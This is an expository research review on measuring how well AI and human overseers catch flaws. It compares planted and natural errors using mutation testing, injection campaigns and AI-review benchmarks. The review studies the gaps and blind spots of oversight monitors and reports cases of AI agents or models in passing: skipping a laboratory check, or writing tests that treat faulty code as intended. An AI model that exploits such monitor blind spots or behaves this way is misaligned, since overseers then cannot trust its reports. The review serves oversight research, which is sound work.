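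| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 42 | 203 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | March | 36 | 200 |
| Reviewer3 | June | 30 | 125 |

Litvak warns against reading much into small gaps between systems. Since every system reviewed the same errors, the best way to compare two systems is to look at the errors that only one of them caught. The two GPT-5.5 settings caught 71 and 66 errors. If 60 of those were the same errors, the first setting caught 11 that the second missed, and the second caught 6 that the first missed. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in three.

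All the systems together caught 93 errors, and the general-purpose models alone caught 91. Nguyen and colleagues also found that pooling helped. Six models running in OpenAIReview together caught 83.3 percent of the errors in their study, while the best one alone caught 71.6 percent.

Pooling would have worked even better if the systems had missed errors independently. GPT-5.5 missed 29 percent of the errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 40 percent, Refine.ink 43 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 58 percent and Reviewer3 70 percent. Multiplying these rates gives 2 percent, so if the misses had been independent, all five systems would have missed about 2 of the same errors. Those five and every other system missed 7, so some errors were evidently hard for all of them.

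All seven were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statements about preregistration (publicly recording a study's plan in advance) and the statement that the authors had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, but no system raised the issue.

Some of the seven errors may not be fair tests. Litvak spot-checked the errors but didn't check all 100 by hand, and a deletion does no harm if the same information appears elsewhere in the paper. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms. The eleven systems in the table made 3,641 comments, including duplicates, or about 364 per paper. An editor who pooled the comments would catch more errors but would have far more to check.

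Nobody can apply Mills's estimate to these papers yet, also because the comments are unchecked, so *n*, the number of natural flaws found, is unknown. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and caught 71 planted errors, which leaves more than 400 comments that might describe natural flaws. If experts confirmed that GPT-5.5 had found 142 natural flaws, the estimate would be 142 ÷ 0.71 = 200 natural flaws in total.

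### Weighting each type of error

Litvak planted errors evenly across the list of types, but natural flaws may not be spread evenly. Litvak therefore suggests having AI systems find natural flaws, sorting them by type, and dividing the number found of each type by the detection rate for planted errors of that type. For example, if the systems catch 10 percent of the planted errors of one type, a researcher would multiply the number of natural flaws found of that type by ten. This applies Mills's estimate separately to each type.

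It can make a large difference. Suppose the 200 planted flaws in the earlier example were 160 wrong figures and 40 deletions, and the overseer caught 144 of the wrong figures and 6 of the deletions. The overall rate is still 75 percent, but it combines 90 percent for wrong figures with 15 percent for deletions. If the 30 natural flaws the overseer found were 27 wrong figures and 3 deletions, the estimates are

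27 ÷ 0.9 = 30 wrong figures

3 ÷ 0.15 = 20 deletions

That makes 50 natural flaws instead of 40, and the overseer missed 20 of them, including 17 deletions. The single rate gave a lower figure because deletions were a larger share of the natural flaws than of the planted ones.

The estimate for deletions is very uncertain, however. With 6 catches in 40, the true catch rate could be from about 7 to 29 percent, so the total number of natural deletions, of which 3 were found, could be from 10 to 42. Finding a fourth would add nearly 7 to the estimate.

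If the overseer catches none of the planted deletions, the method can't estimate how many natural deletions remain. The overseer will probably find no natural ones either, so the calculation becomes 0 ÷ 0, and the work could contain none or hundreds. Litvak recognises this and concludes that the proposal probably won't work yet, because there were some errors that no system caught.

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* describes the same difficulty in an example with 2,000 errors. The method gives estimates of 1,200 easy errors and 600 of medium difficulty, but none for the hard ones because one reviewer found no hard errors. The 1977 report suggests finding out in advance what share of errors is easy. If 60 percent are easy, 1,200 easy errors imply 2,000 in total, including the hard ones. But that share has to come from work whose hard errors are already known, and there may be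 no such record for AI-written work.

Merging a type that nobody catches with an easier type would avoid dividing by zero, but only by assuming that the two are equally easy to catch. Splitting errors into finer types leaves too few in each type to measure a catch rate precisely. With 100 errors and 62 types, Litvak has fewer than two errors per type on average, so the measured rates for most types would be 0, 50 or 100 percent. A larger set would give more precise rates for the types that overseers sometimes catch. For types they never catch, a researcher can only say that the estimate leaves them out.

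### Detection at each level of difficulty

Astronomers measure how detection changes with difficulty by adding artificial signals to real data. The Kepler space telescope found planets from the slight dimming of a star when a planet passed in front of it. Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV*, added simulated planets to the data for 146,295 stars and ran the usual search software. It recovered 45,281 of them, or 31 percent, but the overall rate means little because the researchers deliberately made many signals too faint to detect. They wanted the detection rate at each signal strength, which rose from about zero for the faintest signals to between 90 and 95 percent for strong ones. *All-sky search for short gravitational-wave bursts* (2025) describes a similar test that added signals at nine strengths to measure how strong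 a signal must be for the search to find it half the time. Researchers can reweight such results to match a different mix of signals. Essick, Coughlin and colleagues (2025), in *Compact Binary Coalescence Sensitivity Estimates with Injection Campaigns*, warn that this reweighting fails for any kind of signal that nobody added, because the calculation still produces a number but leaves those signals out without any indication.

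A researcher can reweight detection rates in the same way for flaws at different distances from a work's conclusion. Suppose an overseer catches 95 percent of flaws one step from the conclusion, 75 percent of those three steps away and 40 percent of those six steps away. If equal numbers of flaws are planted at each distance, the overall detection rate is 70 percent. But if 10 percent of natural flaws are one step away, 20 percent are three and 70 percent are six, the rate for natural flaws is 0.1 × 95 + 0.2 × 75 + 0.7 × 40 = 52.5 percent. An overseer who caught 30 natural flaws would then have caught them from an estimated total of 57, instead of 43.

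Flaws are harder to measure this way than planets. Christiansen and colleagues could estimate a signal's strength before the search from the sizes of the planet and star and the noise in the data. A flaw's distance from the conclusion is only a rough guide to how hard it is to find. The researcher also has to know what share of natural flaws lies at each distance, and the flaws the overseer found will include too many easy ones to show this accurately. If some natural flaws are twelve steps from the conclusion and the researcher planted none beyond six, the researcher can't tell from the results how often the overseer catches flaws that far away.

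## What software mutation testing found about artificial faults

Software engineers have worried since the 1970s about whether results on planted faults hold for real ones. They have better evidence on this than anyone else, because old bug reports show which faults a program had and which tests would have caught them. Most of this evidence comes from *mutation testing*, which makes small artificial changes to a program to judge its *test suite*, the collection of automatic checks that programmers run on it.

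### Computing a mutation score

Suppose the shop that offers free delivery from £50 also gives it to members, and charges everyone else £4:

```
def delivery_fee(total, member):
    if member or total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 4
```

The test suite has two tests, both for customers who aren't members, and the program passes them. One expects a £4 fee on a £20 order, and the other expects no fee on an £80 order.

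A tool then applies *mutation operators*, which are rules for making small changes. Common ones replace a number, swap one symbol for a similar one, negate a condition or delete a statement. Each change produces one mutant. The tool runs the tests on every mutant, and a mutant counts as caught (engineers say "killed") if at least one test fails. Six of the possible mutants are:

| Change | Fee on £20 (should be £4) | Fee on £80 (should be £0) | Caught? |
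|---|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | £4 | £0 | No |
| `50` becomes `51` | £4 | £0 | No |
| `or` becomes `and` | £4 | £4 | Yes |
| `return 4` becomes `return 5` | £5 | £0 | Yes |
| The condition is negated | £0 | £4 | Yes |
| `return 0` disappears | £4 | £4 | Yes |

The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests catch, ideally leaving out equivalent mutants, which no test can catch. Here it is 4 out of 6, or 67 percent. Both surviving mutants wrongly charge for an order of exactly £50, so the programmer adds a test for that amount. The new test catches both, and the score rises to 100 percent.

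However, none of the three tests involves a member. If the programmer had forgotten about members and written `if total >= 50`, all three tests would still pass. None of the six mutants contains this fault. A rule that deletes half of a condition would have created it and revealed the gap in the tests.

### Why small changes might be enough

Mutation testing relies on two hypotheses from *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that programmers write correct or nearly correct programs. The *coupling effect* is that tests which catch simple errors also tend to catch much more complex ones.

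Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, explain how the two fit together. If a competent programmer wrote the program, the correct version is either that program or one close to it. If the program passes every test, and every close program that behaves differently fails at least one, then none of those other programs can be correct, so the original must be. There are far too many close programs to try, so the tester tries only those a single small change away and relies on coupling for the rest.

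Budd and colleagues proved that this shortcut works for some very simple programs. One kind is a decision table, a list of rules that each assign a set of actions to a pattern of yes-or-no answers. A table with 20 questions and 10 rules has over a million possible patterns of answers. But it has only 200 entries, and each can change in at most two ways, so there are at most 400 mutants. Tests that use every rule and catch all the non-equivalent mutants will also catch any other table with the same questions and actions that behaves differently from the original.

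The proof assumes that no two rules lead to the same actions, and the guarantee can fail without that condition. Budd and colleagues give an example with two tables of four questions each. Eight tests catch every mutant of the first table. Both tables pass all eight tests, but they differ on another pattern of answers.

Researchers have to test coupling in ordinary programs by experiment. In 1992, Offutt examined whether tests that catch simple faults also catch complex faults made by combining them, and all the results supported the hypothesis. But real mistakes are not random combinations of small changes. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce point out in *Mutations* (2014) that a test suite catching 90 percent of these combinations could still miss most real faults if those faults are among the other 10 percent.

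### How large real mistakes are

Gopinath and colleagues also measured how much code programmers change when they fix a bug. They sampled the histories of more than 5,000 open-source projects in C, Java, Python and Haskell. A typical fix changed three or four tokens (single names, numbers or symbols), while most standard mutation operators change only one. Swapping one operator for another, as when `>=` becomes `>`, made up fewer than one in 1,000 of the changes in bug fixes. Replacing one variable with another made up 10 to 32 percent, depending on the language.

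These figures are rough, partly because software decided which changes were bug fixes and was right about 79 percent of the time. Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021) add in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* that fixes often include unrelated edits, and that a program can be nearly correct without being exactly one mutation away from correct.

Stein and colleagues tried to recreate 397 real Java bugs by applying chains of mutations to the corrected code. They concluded that the competent programmer hypothesis seems to be true, but that the usual mutation operators cannot reliably reproduce real bugs. The operators mainly lacked a way to add new method calls and blocks of code.

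A mutant can be useful even if it looks nothing like a real fault. The test for an order of exactly £50 catches any mistake that produces the wrong fee at £50, whether the programmer mistyped one symbol or rewrote the whole calculation badly. Researchers therefore have to compare what the tests catch, not just the code, to tell whether mutants are good substitutes for real faults.

### Mutants, real faults and faults planted by hand

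Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared mutants with real faults in Space, a program of 5,905 lines from the European Space Agency. Programmers had found 38 real faults in it during testing and use. The researchers drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests each and ran them on the real faults and on a tenth of the possible mutants. They left out any mutant that none of the 13,585 available tests caught, assuming it was equivalent to the original program. The median suite caught 75 percent of the mutants and 76 percent of the real faults.

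The researchers also tested seven much smaller programs, in which ten people had planted faults by hand, trying to make them realistic. In all seven, the suites caught a smaller share of the hand-planted faults than of the mutants. The gap ranged from 6 to 34 percentage points and averaged 22. On average, a single test caught a hand-planted fault 3.5 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for a real fault in Space.

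The people who built the set threw out 38 percent of their original faults because 350 or more tests caught them, and another 18 percent because they were too hard to catch. Gopinath and colleagues object that faults selected this way don't show how hard hand-planted faults are in general. The objection seems right, so the set doesn't establish that people write harder faults than fixed rules do. The filters in FLAWS created the same problem for research papers.

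The close match also comes from a single program, Space. Two other researchers, Namin and Kakarla, studied Space with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between a test suite's mutation score and its detection of real faults.

### How many real faults are coupled to mutants

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, ran a much larger study, with 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs and about 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they took the tests developers had added when fixing it, each of which fails on the faulty program and passes on the corrected one. They then checked whether adding the test to the suite also caught any mutants the other tests had missed. If it did, they counted the fault as coupled to those mutants.

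By this standard, 73 percent of the real faults were coupled to at least one mutant. The researchers examined the other 95 by hand:

| Why no mutant was coupled to the fault | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An existing operator was too limited | 25 | Two inputs to a function in the wrong order |
| The tools lacked a suitable operator | 7 | A missing step that makes text safe to display |
| No obvious operator could produce the fault | 63 | The wrong algorithm |

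Of the 63 faults in the last row, 37 came from an incorrect algorithm that the developers had to change or replace. Another was in code that tested whether either of two whole numbers was zero by multiplying them and checking for a product of zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, 65,536 × 65,536 is too large to store, so the computer records it as zero.

More specialised operators can produce mutants coupled to some of these faults. Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2016), in *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better*, built operators from each project's own code. One, for example, replaces a function's name with that of another function in the project that takes the same kinds of input. Together with the standard operators, these produced mutants coupled to 80 percent of 253 real faults, but also about four times as many mutants as the standard operators alone.

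The 73 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a fault needed only one mutant to count as coupled. Some of the coupling also arose because the added test ran code that no other test had run. Of the 222 added tests that did this, 94 percent caught new mutants, with an average of 28. Of the 258 that ran no new lines, 59 percent caught new mutants, with an average of two. With roughly 640 mutants per fault, catching two more would raise the mutation score by about 0.3 percentage points. A suite that misses a real fault can therefore score almost the same as one that catches it.

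The real faults were a selected group too. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes, and kept only those where they could isolate the fix and find a test that exposed the fault. The study therefore left out faults that nobody had noticed or that no automatic test could reproduce.

### The effect of a suite's size

Just and colleagues also automatically generated 35,141 test suites to see whether suites with higher mutation scores were better at catching real faults. For 182 of 194 faults, the suites that caught the fault had significantly higher scores than the suites that missed it. This held even when they counted only mutants in code that both suites ran.

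But the suites differed greatly in size. Those from one tool setting averaged 21 tests, and those from another tool nearly 48,000. Size alone can create a correlation between mutation score and real faults caught. Suppose suites of 10 tests catch about 40 percent of mutants and 20 percent of real faults, while suites of 100 tests catch about 80 and 60 percent. Across all these suites, a higher mutation score goes with catching more real faults, but among suites of the same size, the score might not predict at all which suite catches more.

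Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, using real faults in C and Java programs, including those Just and colleagues had collected. When they held suite size fixed, all the correlations between mutation score and real fault detection were weak. Even so, the suites with the highest mutation scores caught significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size.

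### Why the studies disagree about mutants

Researchers who ask whether mutants are "valid substitutes" for real faults often have different uses in mind. Some want to rank test suites, others to predict what share of real faults a suite will catch, and others to find what a suite fails to test.

Mutants can rank test suites correctly and still give a poor estimate of how many real faults each suite catches. If one suite catches 90 percent of mutants and 60 percent of real faults, and another catches 80 and 50 percent, the ranking is right but the mutants overstate both detection rates by 30 points. Estimates for individual suites can also be wrong when the averages match. In Space, the average detection rates for mutants and real faults were almost equal, but individual suites caught from 53 to 97 percent of the real faults and only from 65 to 82 percent of the mutants. Some of the extra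 spread for real faults is chance, because there were only 38 of them.

Rankings based on mutants can also be wrong for real faults. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (Luo, Moran and colleagues, 2018) compared eight methods of ordering tests to find faults early. The method that did best on mutants was not always the best on the 357 real faults, and the agreement between the two varied from program to program.

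In the same study, mutants overstated how well the methods performed by about 20 percent on average. The researchers then removed trivial mutants, which are very easy to catch, and redundant ones, which tests catch whenever they catch some other mutant. The remaining mutants understated performance by about 3 percent. A researcher could therefore move the estimate in either direction by choosing different mutants, and would need real faults to know which set gave the right estimate.

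Mutants can usefully reveal gaps in the tests even if the mutation score predicts nothing. The mutant that changed 50 to 51, for example, showed that nobody had tested an order of exactly £50. Meta uses mutants in this way. A language model plants a specific kind of fault in the company's code, such as the privacy bugs that Foster and colleagues examined, and then writes a test that catches it. Engineers decide whether to accept the test. Some evidence suggests that this also helps with real faults. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites a study at Google in which tests written to catch mutants also detected real bugs in production systems.

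Mutation testing can't reveal missing tests for kinds of fault that no mutation operator produces. A programmer who adds tests until they catch every mutant may still have no test that would catch a wrong algorithm.

### When the verdict varies

A conventional test gives the same result each time, but a test of a neural network can give a different result after the network is retrained, because training involves chance. Two networks trained by the same program on the same data can give different answers, so an input may expose a fault in some trained copies and not in others.

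Ahmed and colleagues therefore train each version of a network several times and estimate the probability that each input exposes the fault. They then compare mutants with real faults using two measures. Coupling strength is the extent to which inputs that expose a mutant also expose the real fault. The second measure is the total overlap between the inputs that expose the mutant and those that expose the real fault.

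These measures can give very different results. Ignoring the probabilities, suppose 10 inputs expose a mutant, 40 expose the real fault, and 8 expose both. Coupling strength is 80 percent, because 8 of the 10 inputs that expose the mutant also expose the fault. The overlap is 19 percent, because only 8 of the 42 inputs that expose at least one of them expose both. This mutant is good for suggesting useful tests, but it is much harder to catch than the real fault and would give a misleading detection rate.

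The researchers compared two ways of making mutants. One alters the training data or the training program and then trains a new network. The other alters a trained network, for example by changing its weights. The mutants made before training were closer to real faults on both measures, but they take much longer to make because each one requires new training. Other studies cited by the researchers found that altering trained networks was about 60 to 150 times faster.

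The equivalent for a data analysis would be to corrupt an AI's instructions or data before it writes the analysis, instead of editing the finished text. The resulting flaw would affect everything the AI wrote afterwards, as a natural flaw does. Experiments on neural networks can't show whether overseers would catch such flaws at a more realistic rate.

### Whether the findings apply to overseers

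The reason coupling works in test suites may not apply to an overseer who reads the code. A test runs the program and compares the result with the right answer, so it catches any mistake that changes the result, including mistakes the test's author never imagined. An overseer can notice `>` where the shop's policy requires `>=` by comparing one symbol with one rule, and could still overlook that the program checks the total before subtracting a discount.

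An overseer may also find simple flaws harder to catch than complex ones. GPT-5.5, for example, caught a smaller share of errors within single equations than of errors in experimental design. These averages don't show whether reviews that catch one kind of error also tend to catch the other, which is what coupling would mean for an overseer. No one has yet measured an equivalent for overseers of the 73 percent that Just and colleagues found in software.

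Coupling is more plausible when the overseer runs a check. Someone who recalculates a total from the raw data will notice any error that changes the total, just as a test would. Catching planted numerical errors this way is probably some evidence that the overseer would catch natural ones, but little evidence about whether they would question the choice of data.

A test suite also runs the same way on the hundredth mutant as on the first, so mutation testing has no equivalent of the prevalence effect or of declining attention.

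False alarms are also less of a problem. The tester begins with tests that pass on the original program, so if one fails on a mutant, the change is normally the cause.

An overseer can also be talked out of an objection. A comment that defends a mistake has no effect on a test, but it may convince a reader. Even the code itself can mislead an AI system about what the program is supposed to do. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three large Python projects. They kept only mutants that the project's own tests missed and at least one other test could catch, then had a language model read the faulty code and write new tests.

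Depending on the project, between 2.4 and 4.8 percent of the new tests revealed the fault. Between 8 and 17 percent passed on the faulty program and failed on the correct one, so they checked for the faulty behaviour as if it were intended. A programmer who relied on one of these tests would get a warning only when somebody fixed the fault. The model had up to six rounds to revise each test until it passed on the faulty code, which made tests that revealed faults less likely, though many existing tools work this way.

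Several of the practical lessons apply to both test suites and overseers. Throwing out easy faults lowers the detection rate, and so does throwing out near-duplicates if most of them are easy to catch. The operators also determine which kinds of fault the set can contain, and the faults that mutants most often failed to represent have close counterparts in written work. For example, a wrong algorithm resembles a poor choice of comparison town in the bus-lane argument, since neither is a small slip in otherwise sound work.

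The problem of suite size has a close equivalent in oversight. An overseer who spends longer on a review, or makes more comments, will probably catch more flaws, both planted and natural. If researchers compare brief reviews with exhaustive ones, the two catch rates will rise together even if catching planted flaws doesn't indicate skill. They should compare overseers who spend similar time and make similar numbers of comments.

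Missed flaws can reveal gaps in an overseer's work, just as surviving mutants do in a test suite, but the overseer's gaps are harder to close. Once a programmer adds a test for orders of £50, the suite checks that amount on every run. Training a person may not have such a lasting effect, as the BMJ found with its referees.

To measure coupling for overseers, researchers would need pieces of AI work with confirmed natural flaws and a corrected version of each. They could plant flaws in the corrected versions, have many overseers review these and the originals, and see whether overseers who catch more of the planted flaws also catch more of the natural ones. Like the software studies, this experiment would include only natural flaws that someone had already found.

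## Whether planted and natural flaws are caught at the same rate

Several research teams have given overseers both planted and natural flaws, compared how many they caught, and got opposite results. AI models reviewing hardware code missed three times as many natural bugs as planted ones, while people reviewing ChatGPT's programs in 2024 had more trouble with the planted bugs. Both results can be right because the teams chose their flaws in very different ways.

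### Two kinds of bug in the same 42 designs

The best-controlled comparison comes from chip design, where engineers describe a chip's circuits in code and test that code in a simulator before the chip is made. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, asked twelve AI models to read short pieces of this code, called modules, and decide without running them whether each one met its specification.

For each of 42 designs, Mahmud had a correct module, a module with a natural bug and a mutant. The natural bugs came from failed attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder, an older family of models, to write the module from its specification. The mutants were correct modules with one small change, such as a flipped comparison. In simulation, the correct modules passed their tests and the faulty ones failed.

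The twelve models made 504 judgements of each kind of bug. They approved natural bugs 28 times (5.6 percent) and mutants 9 times (1.8 percent). The detection rates, 94.4 and 98.2 percent, differ by less than four points, but they predict 56 missed bugs per 1,000 for natural bugs and 18 for mutants. The models rejected correct modules about equally often in both halves of the experiment (22 and 21 percent), so they didn't catch more mutants just by being more suspicious.

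The 504 judgements of natural bugs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because all twelve models read the same 42 bugs and a few hard ones could account for many of the misses. Llama 3.3 70B, an old model, accounted for 9 of the 28 misses on natural bugs and 4 of the 9 on mutants. The other eleven models missed natural bugs 19 times and mutants 5 times, out of 462 judgements of each, so the gap does not depend on Llama. Ten of the twelve models missed more natural bugs than mutants, but no single model's gap was large enough to rule out chance.

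The size of the gap also depends on the kind of mutant. In the full set of 50 mutants, the models missed those that swapped the two outcomes of a conditional expression 5.0 percent of the time (6 of 120). They missed the other mutants 0.8 percent of the time (4 of 480). A set containing only the swapped-outcome mutants might have shown almost no difference from the natural bugs.

Mahmud scored only verdicts in this comparison. GPT-4.1 rejected more than 40 percent of the correct modules, so it probably caught some bugs by luck. In a larger set of 114 faulty modules with no mutants, Mahmud also checked the explanations. Llama called 74 percent of these modules buggy but correctly explained the bug in only 41 percent. Scoring explanations for the mutants too would show whether the gap between natural and planted bugs is wider than the gap in verdicts.

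### The false blind spot

The larger set had 120 faulty modules until Mahmud found that six were not faulty. They had failed their tests because of quirks in how the simulator handles time. Three of the six had the same logic as the correct module but contained an explicit delay that made their output lag behind the test's clock.

The models usually approved these six modules, and the scoring counted each approval as a missed bug. The six accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses. Removing them cut the models' overall miss rate from 8.2 to 4.3 percent.

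The three modules with delays had also created an apparent blind spot. They were among ten of the original 120 modules that came from a version of the code-writing model with extra training. Most reviewers seemed to miss 30 to 50 percent of the bugs in those ten, but nine of the twelve reviewers missed none in the seven modules without delays.

Mahmud made this check after the models had finished, looking for modules that had barely failed their tests and for code that set delays or starting values. These criteria do not depend on what the reviewers said, whereas checking only the bugs the models missed could have biased the result.

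### Planted contradictions and withdrawn papers

*Beyond Imitation* compares planted and natural flaws in research papers. The planted flaws are 1,164 contradictions that GPT-4.1 wrote into 257 AI conference papers. The natural flaws are errors in 211 papers that were posted online and then withdrawn, each with a comment giving the reason.

The researchers tested their own reviewing system, MLR, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, and three systems that run on older OpenAI models. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these. OpenAI's o3 judged whether each review had found the flaw. For withdrawn papers, it applied two rules. The strict rule required the review to identify the exact problem in the comment, while the looser one accepted a similar problem.

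| System | Planted, main claims | Planted, all | Withdrawn, strict rule | Withdrawn, looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLR | 73.4% | 41.0% | 16.1% | 26.1% |
| LLM-Review | 14.6% | 6.4% | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| AI Reviewer | 11.2% | 6.5% | 9.0% | 13.7% |
| AgentReview | 14.8% | 6.0% | 5.7% | 18.5% |

The researchers write that every system did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. That is true if we compare real mistakes, scored under the strict rule, with planted contradictions of a paper's main claims. This comparison is defensible, since an error that makes someone withdraw a paper is usually serious. But when we compare real mistakes with the whole planted set, AI Reviewer did better on the real ones under either rule. AgentReview did slightly worse on them under the strict rule and three times as well under the looser one.

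MLR did worse on the real mistakes in every comparison, but the two sets differ in other ways that could explain this. Half of the withdrawn papers are in mathematics, and some are 30 pages long. Under the looser rule, MLR found 35 percent of the errors in mathematics papers of up to 10 pages and 14 percent in those of 21 to 30 pages. It found 11 of 31 errors in computer science papers (35 percent), not far from its 41 percent on the planted set, but with only 31 papers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 21 to 53 percent.

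The scoring was also harder on the natural flaws. For a planted flaw, the judge had the original paragraph and the altered one, which together showed exactly what the flaw was. For a withdrawn paper, it had only the comment, which could be vague. One comment mentioned only a flaw in Lemma 9. MLR's review criticized the paper for not convincingly establishing Lemma 9, but the judge did not count this as an exact match.

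The gap is larger still in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), which tests five models on reviewing changes to code. It scores them by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the detection rate with the share of complaints that are correct. F1 fell from 0.847 to 0.066 when the researchers counted only real samples. They note that their planted bugs were small (a median of five lines), followed familiar patterns and appeared one at a time.

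False alarms lower F1 too, so detection did not necessarily fall by a factor of twelve. The models also could not have found some of the bugs from what they were shown. Four of the five models caught no performance bugs, such as a database query that becomes too slow, and the fifth caught 4.5 percent. Spotting such a bug often requires knowing how much data the program will handle, which the changed lines don't show.

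### Bugs planted to get past a critic

OpenAI got the opposite result with CriticGPT, its model for criticising code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers to real requests. The programmers then described each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.

The programmers also had to run an AI critic on each bug three times and check that it missed the bug at least once. McAleese and colleagues didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the researchers to find. The researchers replaced the critic with a newer one twice during the project, so later bugs had to get past a better critic.

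The natural bugs came from ChatGPT answers that a person had already given a low score, with a clear explanation of what was wrong. Other programmers, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed code with natural bugs and code with planted ones, spending about 50 minutes on each review. Raters more often judged that a review covered every clear and serious problem when the bug was natural. They also considered the planted bugs more severe on average.

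Completeness is only an indirect measure of how hard the known bug was to find, because a review could mention that bug and leave out another. Still, the result fits how the researchers chose the bugs, since, as they acknowledge, a person had already caught every natural one.

### How selection can produce either result

Choosing flaws in these ways can create a large gap in catch rates between two sets that started out equally hard. Suppose there are 100 natural bugs and 100 planted ones, and half of each set are obvious and half subtle. Suppose also that the person who first checks the natural bugs, the critic that screens the planted ones and the overseer being tested each catch 80 percent of obvious bugs and 20 percent of subtle ones. The overseer would then catch 50 percent of either full set.

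The natural set contains only the bugs that the first person caught, 40 obvious and 10 subtle. If the overseer is equally likely to catch each bug within a group, the overseer catches on average 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 of these 50, or 68 percent.

The researchers keep only the planted bugs that the critic misses at least once in three tries. The critic catches an obvious bug all three times with probability 0.8³, or about 51 percent, so about 24 of the 50 obvious bugs remain. Nearly all the subtle ones remain too. The overseer catches about 40 percent of this set. The planted bugs look much harder than the natural ones only because of which bugs the researchers kept.

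Natural flaws that nobody has caught are harder to study, but the CriticGPT project found some. The researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, they had someone review the answer alongside the criticism. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewer agreed there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without seeing any criticism, only 6 percent received similarly poor ratings. A set of natural flaws taken from the first person's low ratings would leave out every flaw in the answers rated "flawless".

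A later OpenAI test has the same selection problem, because it used bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and a person had confirmed. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) measured how many of these bugs GPT-5.1-Codex found in OpenAI's own code with different amounts of computation. GPT-5.1-Codex found a large share of the serious ones even with little computation.

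An AI reviewer had already found every bug in that test. A newer model from the same company may notice many of the same things, so it should catch a larger share of these bugs than of all the bugs in the code. Trębacz and colleagues note that their test includes only issues people have already identified. If the reviewer reports something new, the test can't show whether that report is correct.

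They also found that the reviewer caught more of the known bugs in code written by people than in code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding system. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed the Codex code, so it may have been worse at spotting its own kind of mistake. The two sets of known bugs may also have differed in difficulty. In either case, a reviewer can catch different authors' natural flaws at different rates, so even if it catches planted and natural flaws at the same rate in one author's work, it may not do so in another's.

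Mahmud's comparison largely avoids these problems because it used a simulator, not a reviewer, to select the bugs. Whether a planted or natural bug was included didn't depend on whether a person had caught or missed it. That makes the comparison the best evidence so far that natural flaws can be harder to catch than simple planted ones. But it covers only short modules and one kind of planted flaw, and it leaves out any bug the simulator's tests would miss.

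### Reweighting by type

A planted set can also give the wrong detection rate because it contains the wrong mix of flaws. Suppose an overseer catches 90 percent of local slips, such as a wrong sign, and 30 percent of conceptual gaps, such as a badly chosen comparison. If 80 percent of the planted flaws are slips, the overall detection rate is

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 percent

If only 30 percent of the natural flaws are slips, the rate for those is

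0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 30 = 48 percent

The overseer catches each type of flaw at the same rate in both sets, so a researcher who knows the mix of types among natural flaws can calculate the 48 percent catch rate for natural flaws from the planted results.

The flaws that the overseer finds don't accurately reflect that mix. With 30 slips and 70 gaps, this overseer would find 27 slips and 21 gaps. Slips would then be 56 percent of the flaws found, and weighting by that share gives a detection rate of 64 percent, still far too high. Litvak's method of dividing each count by its detection rate recovers the 30 slips and 70 gaps, but only if the overseer catches natural flaws of each type as often as planted ones.

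The mix of planted flaws can also change which overseer looks better. On the astrophysics papers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Claude Code and GPT-5.5 caught almost the same share of planted errors when both had the long instructions, but they were good at catching different kinds of errors.

| Type of planted error | Claude Code | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 26.7% | 18.2% |
| Numbers | 91.1% | 79.5% |
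| Mathematics | 71.4% | 75.6% |
| General issues | 55.6% | 72.7% |
| All | 61.0% | 61.3% |

Suppose the natural errors in these papers were 40 percent citations, 40 percent numbers, 10 percent mathematics and 10 percent general issues. At the rates in the table, Claude Code would catch 60 percent and GPT-5.5 would catch 54 percent. If the errors were instead 60 percent general issues, 20 percent mathematics, 10 percent citations and 10 percent numbers, Claude Code would catch 59 percent and GPT-5.5 would catch 69 percent. These figures are rough because the rates for each type are uncertain by about 8 to 16 points in either direction. The researchers also warn that their error types may not reflect those that occur naturally.

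An overseer can also have a high overall catch rate and still miss every flaw of one type. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers planted flaws in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. An existing automatic grader caught 91 percent of the flaws but approved all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check.

The researchers then used a set of rules to check each step of 587 unaltered runs that the grader had approved, and the rules flagged nine. In all nine, the agent had correctly placed no order but had never looked up the laboratory result needed to justify that decision. The grader had also missed this fault every time it was planted, so the catch rate for that type of fault was a better guide to these natural misses than the overall rate of 91 percent.

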